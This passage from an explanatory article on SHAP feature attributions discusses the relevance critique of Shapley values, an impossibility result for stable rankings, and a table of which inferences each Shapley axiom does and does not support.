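Létoffé and colleagues tested the probability version on six small decision trees by running the SHAP software on a model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 predictions, and the modified version never did. The trees came from an earlier paper on the failures of SHAP, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. The probability version also has no general guarantee, and for a model with only two classes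 it is essentially the original game.

The guarantee game's scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show how many points or dollars each feature contributed to a prediction. An analyst also can't get a forest's scores by adding up its trees' scores, because summing over the trees doesn't determine whether a set of features guarantees the forest's prediction. For some classifiers, computing the scores is NP-hard even though ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

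One reply to the critique is that relevance and Shapley values can differ because they measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because its value can neither keep nor change the prediction. They assume that importance must mean relevance. But in the three-feature classifier, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected prediction from 17/12 to 5/3 for someone who doesn't yet know x1, and the attribution of 1/12 reflects that.

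Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so a feature that matters for one combination of values in a million is as relevant as one that decides most cases. Its definition also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Despite these limits, the critique refutes a popular reading of SHAP, in which the features with the largest attributions are the ones that keep the prediction from changing.

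Rankings are even less reliable as statements about the data. If two columns are nearly identical, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features). Faithful rankings differ when the models rely on different columns, so a stable ranking is wrong about one of the models unless it ranks the two columns as tied. This applies to every attribution method, whatever axioms it satisfies.

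### Safe and unsafe inferences

Any inference from the axioms also depends on the attributions being exact. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built image networks by hand so that they knew which pixels mattered and how. Deep SHAP found the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Deep SHAP is an approximation and can violate symmetry, so this result isn't evidence against exact Shapley values.

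For exact Shapley values, each axiom supports some inferences and not others:

| Axiom | Safe to infer | Not safe to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | If a report lists only some attributions, the rest add up to whatever part of the prediction's difference from the no-feature value is still missing. | Changing or removing a feature would move the prediction by its attribution. |
| Dummy | Under baseline or marginal removal, the model uses every feature with a nonzero attribution. | The model doesn't use a feature whose attribution is zero. |
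| Symmetry | Two features with different attributions add different amounts to at least one coalition. | Two features with equal attributions play the same role in the model. |
| Additivity | The attributions for the trees of a forest add up to those for the forest, if the players and the removal rule stay the same. | The attributions of two features add up to what the pair would get as a single player. |
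| Strong monotonicity | If a feature's attribution falls when one model replaces another, at least one of its marginal contributions has fallen. | Raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the prediction. |
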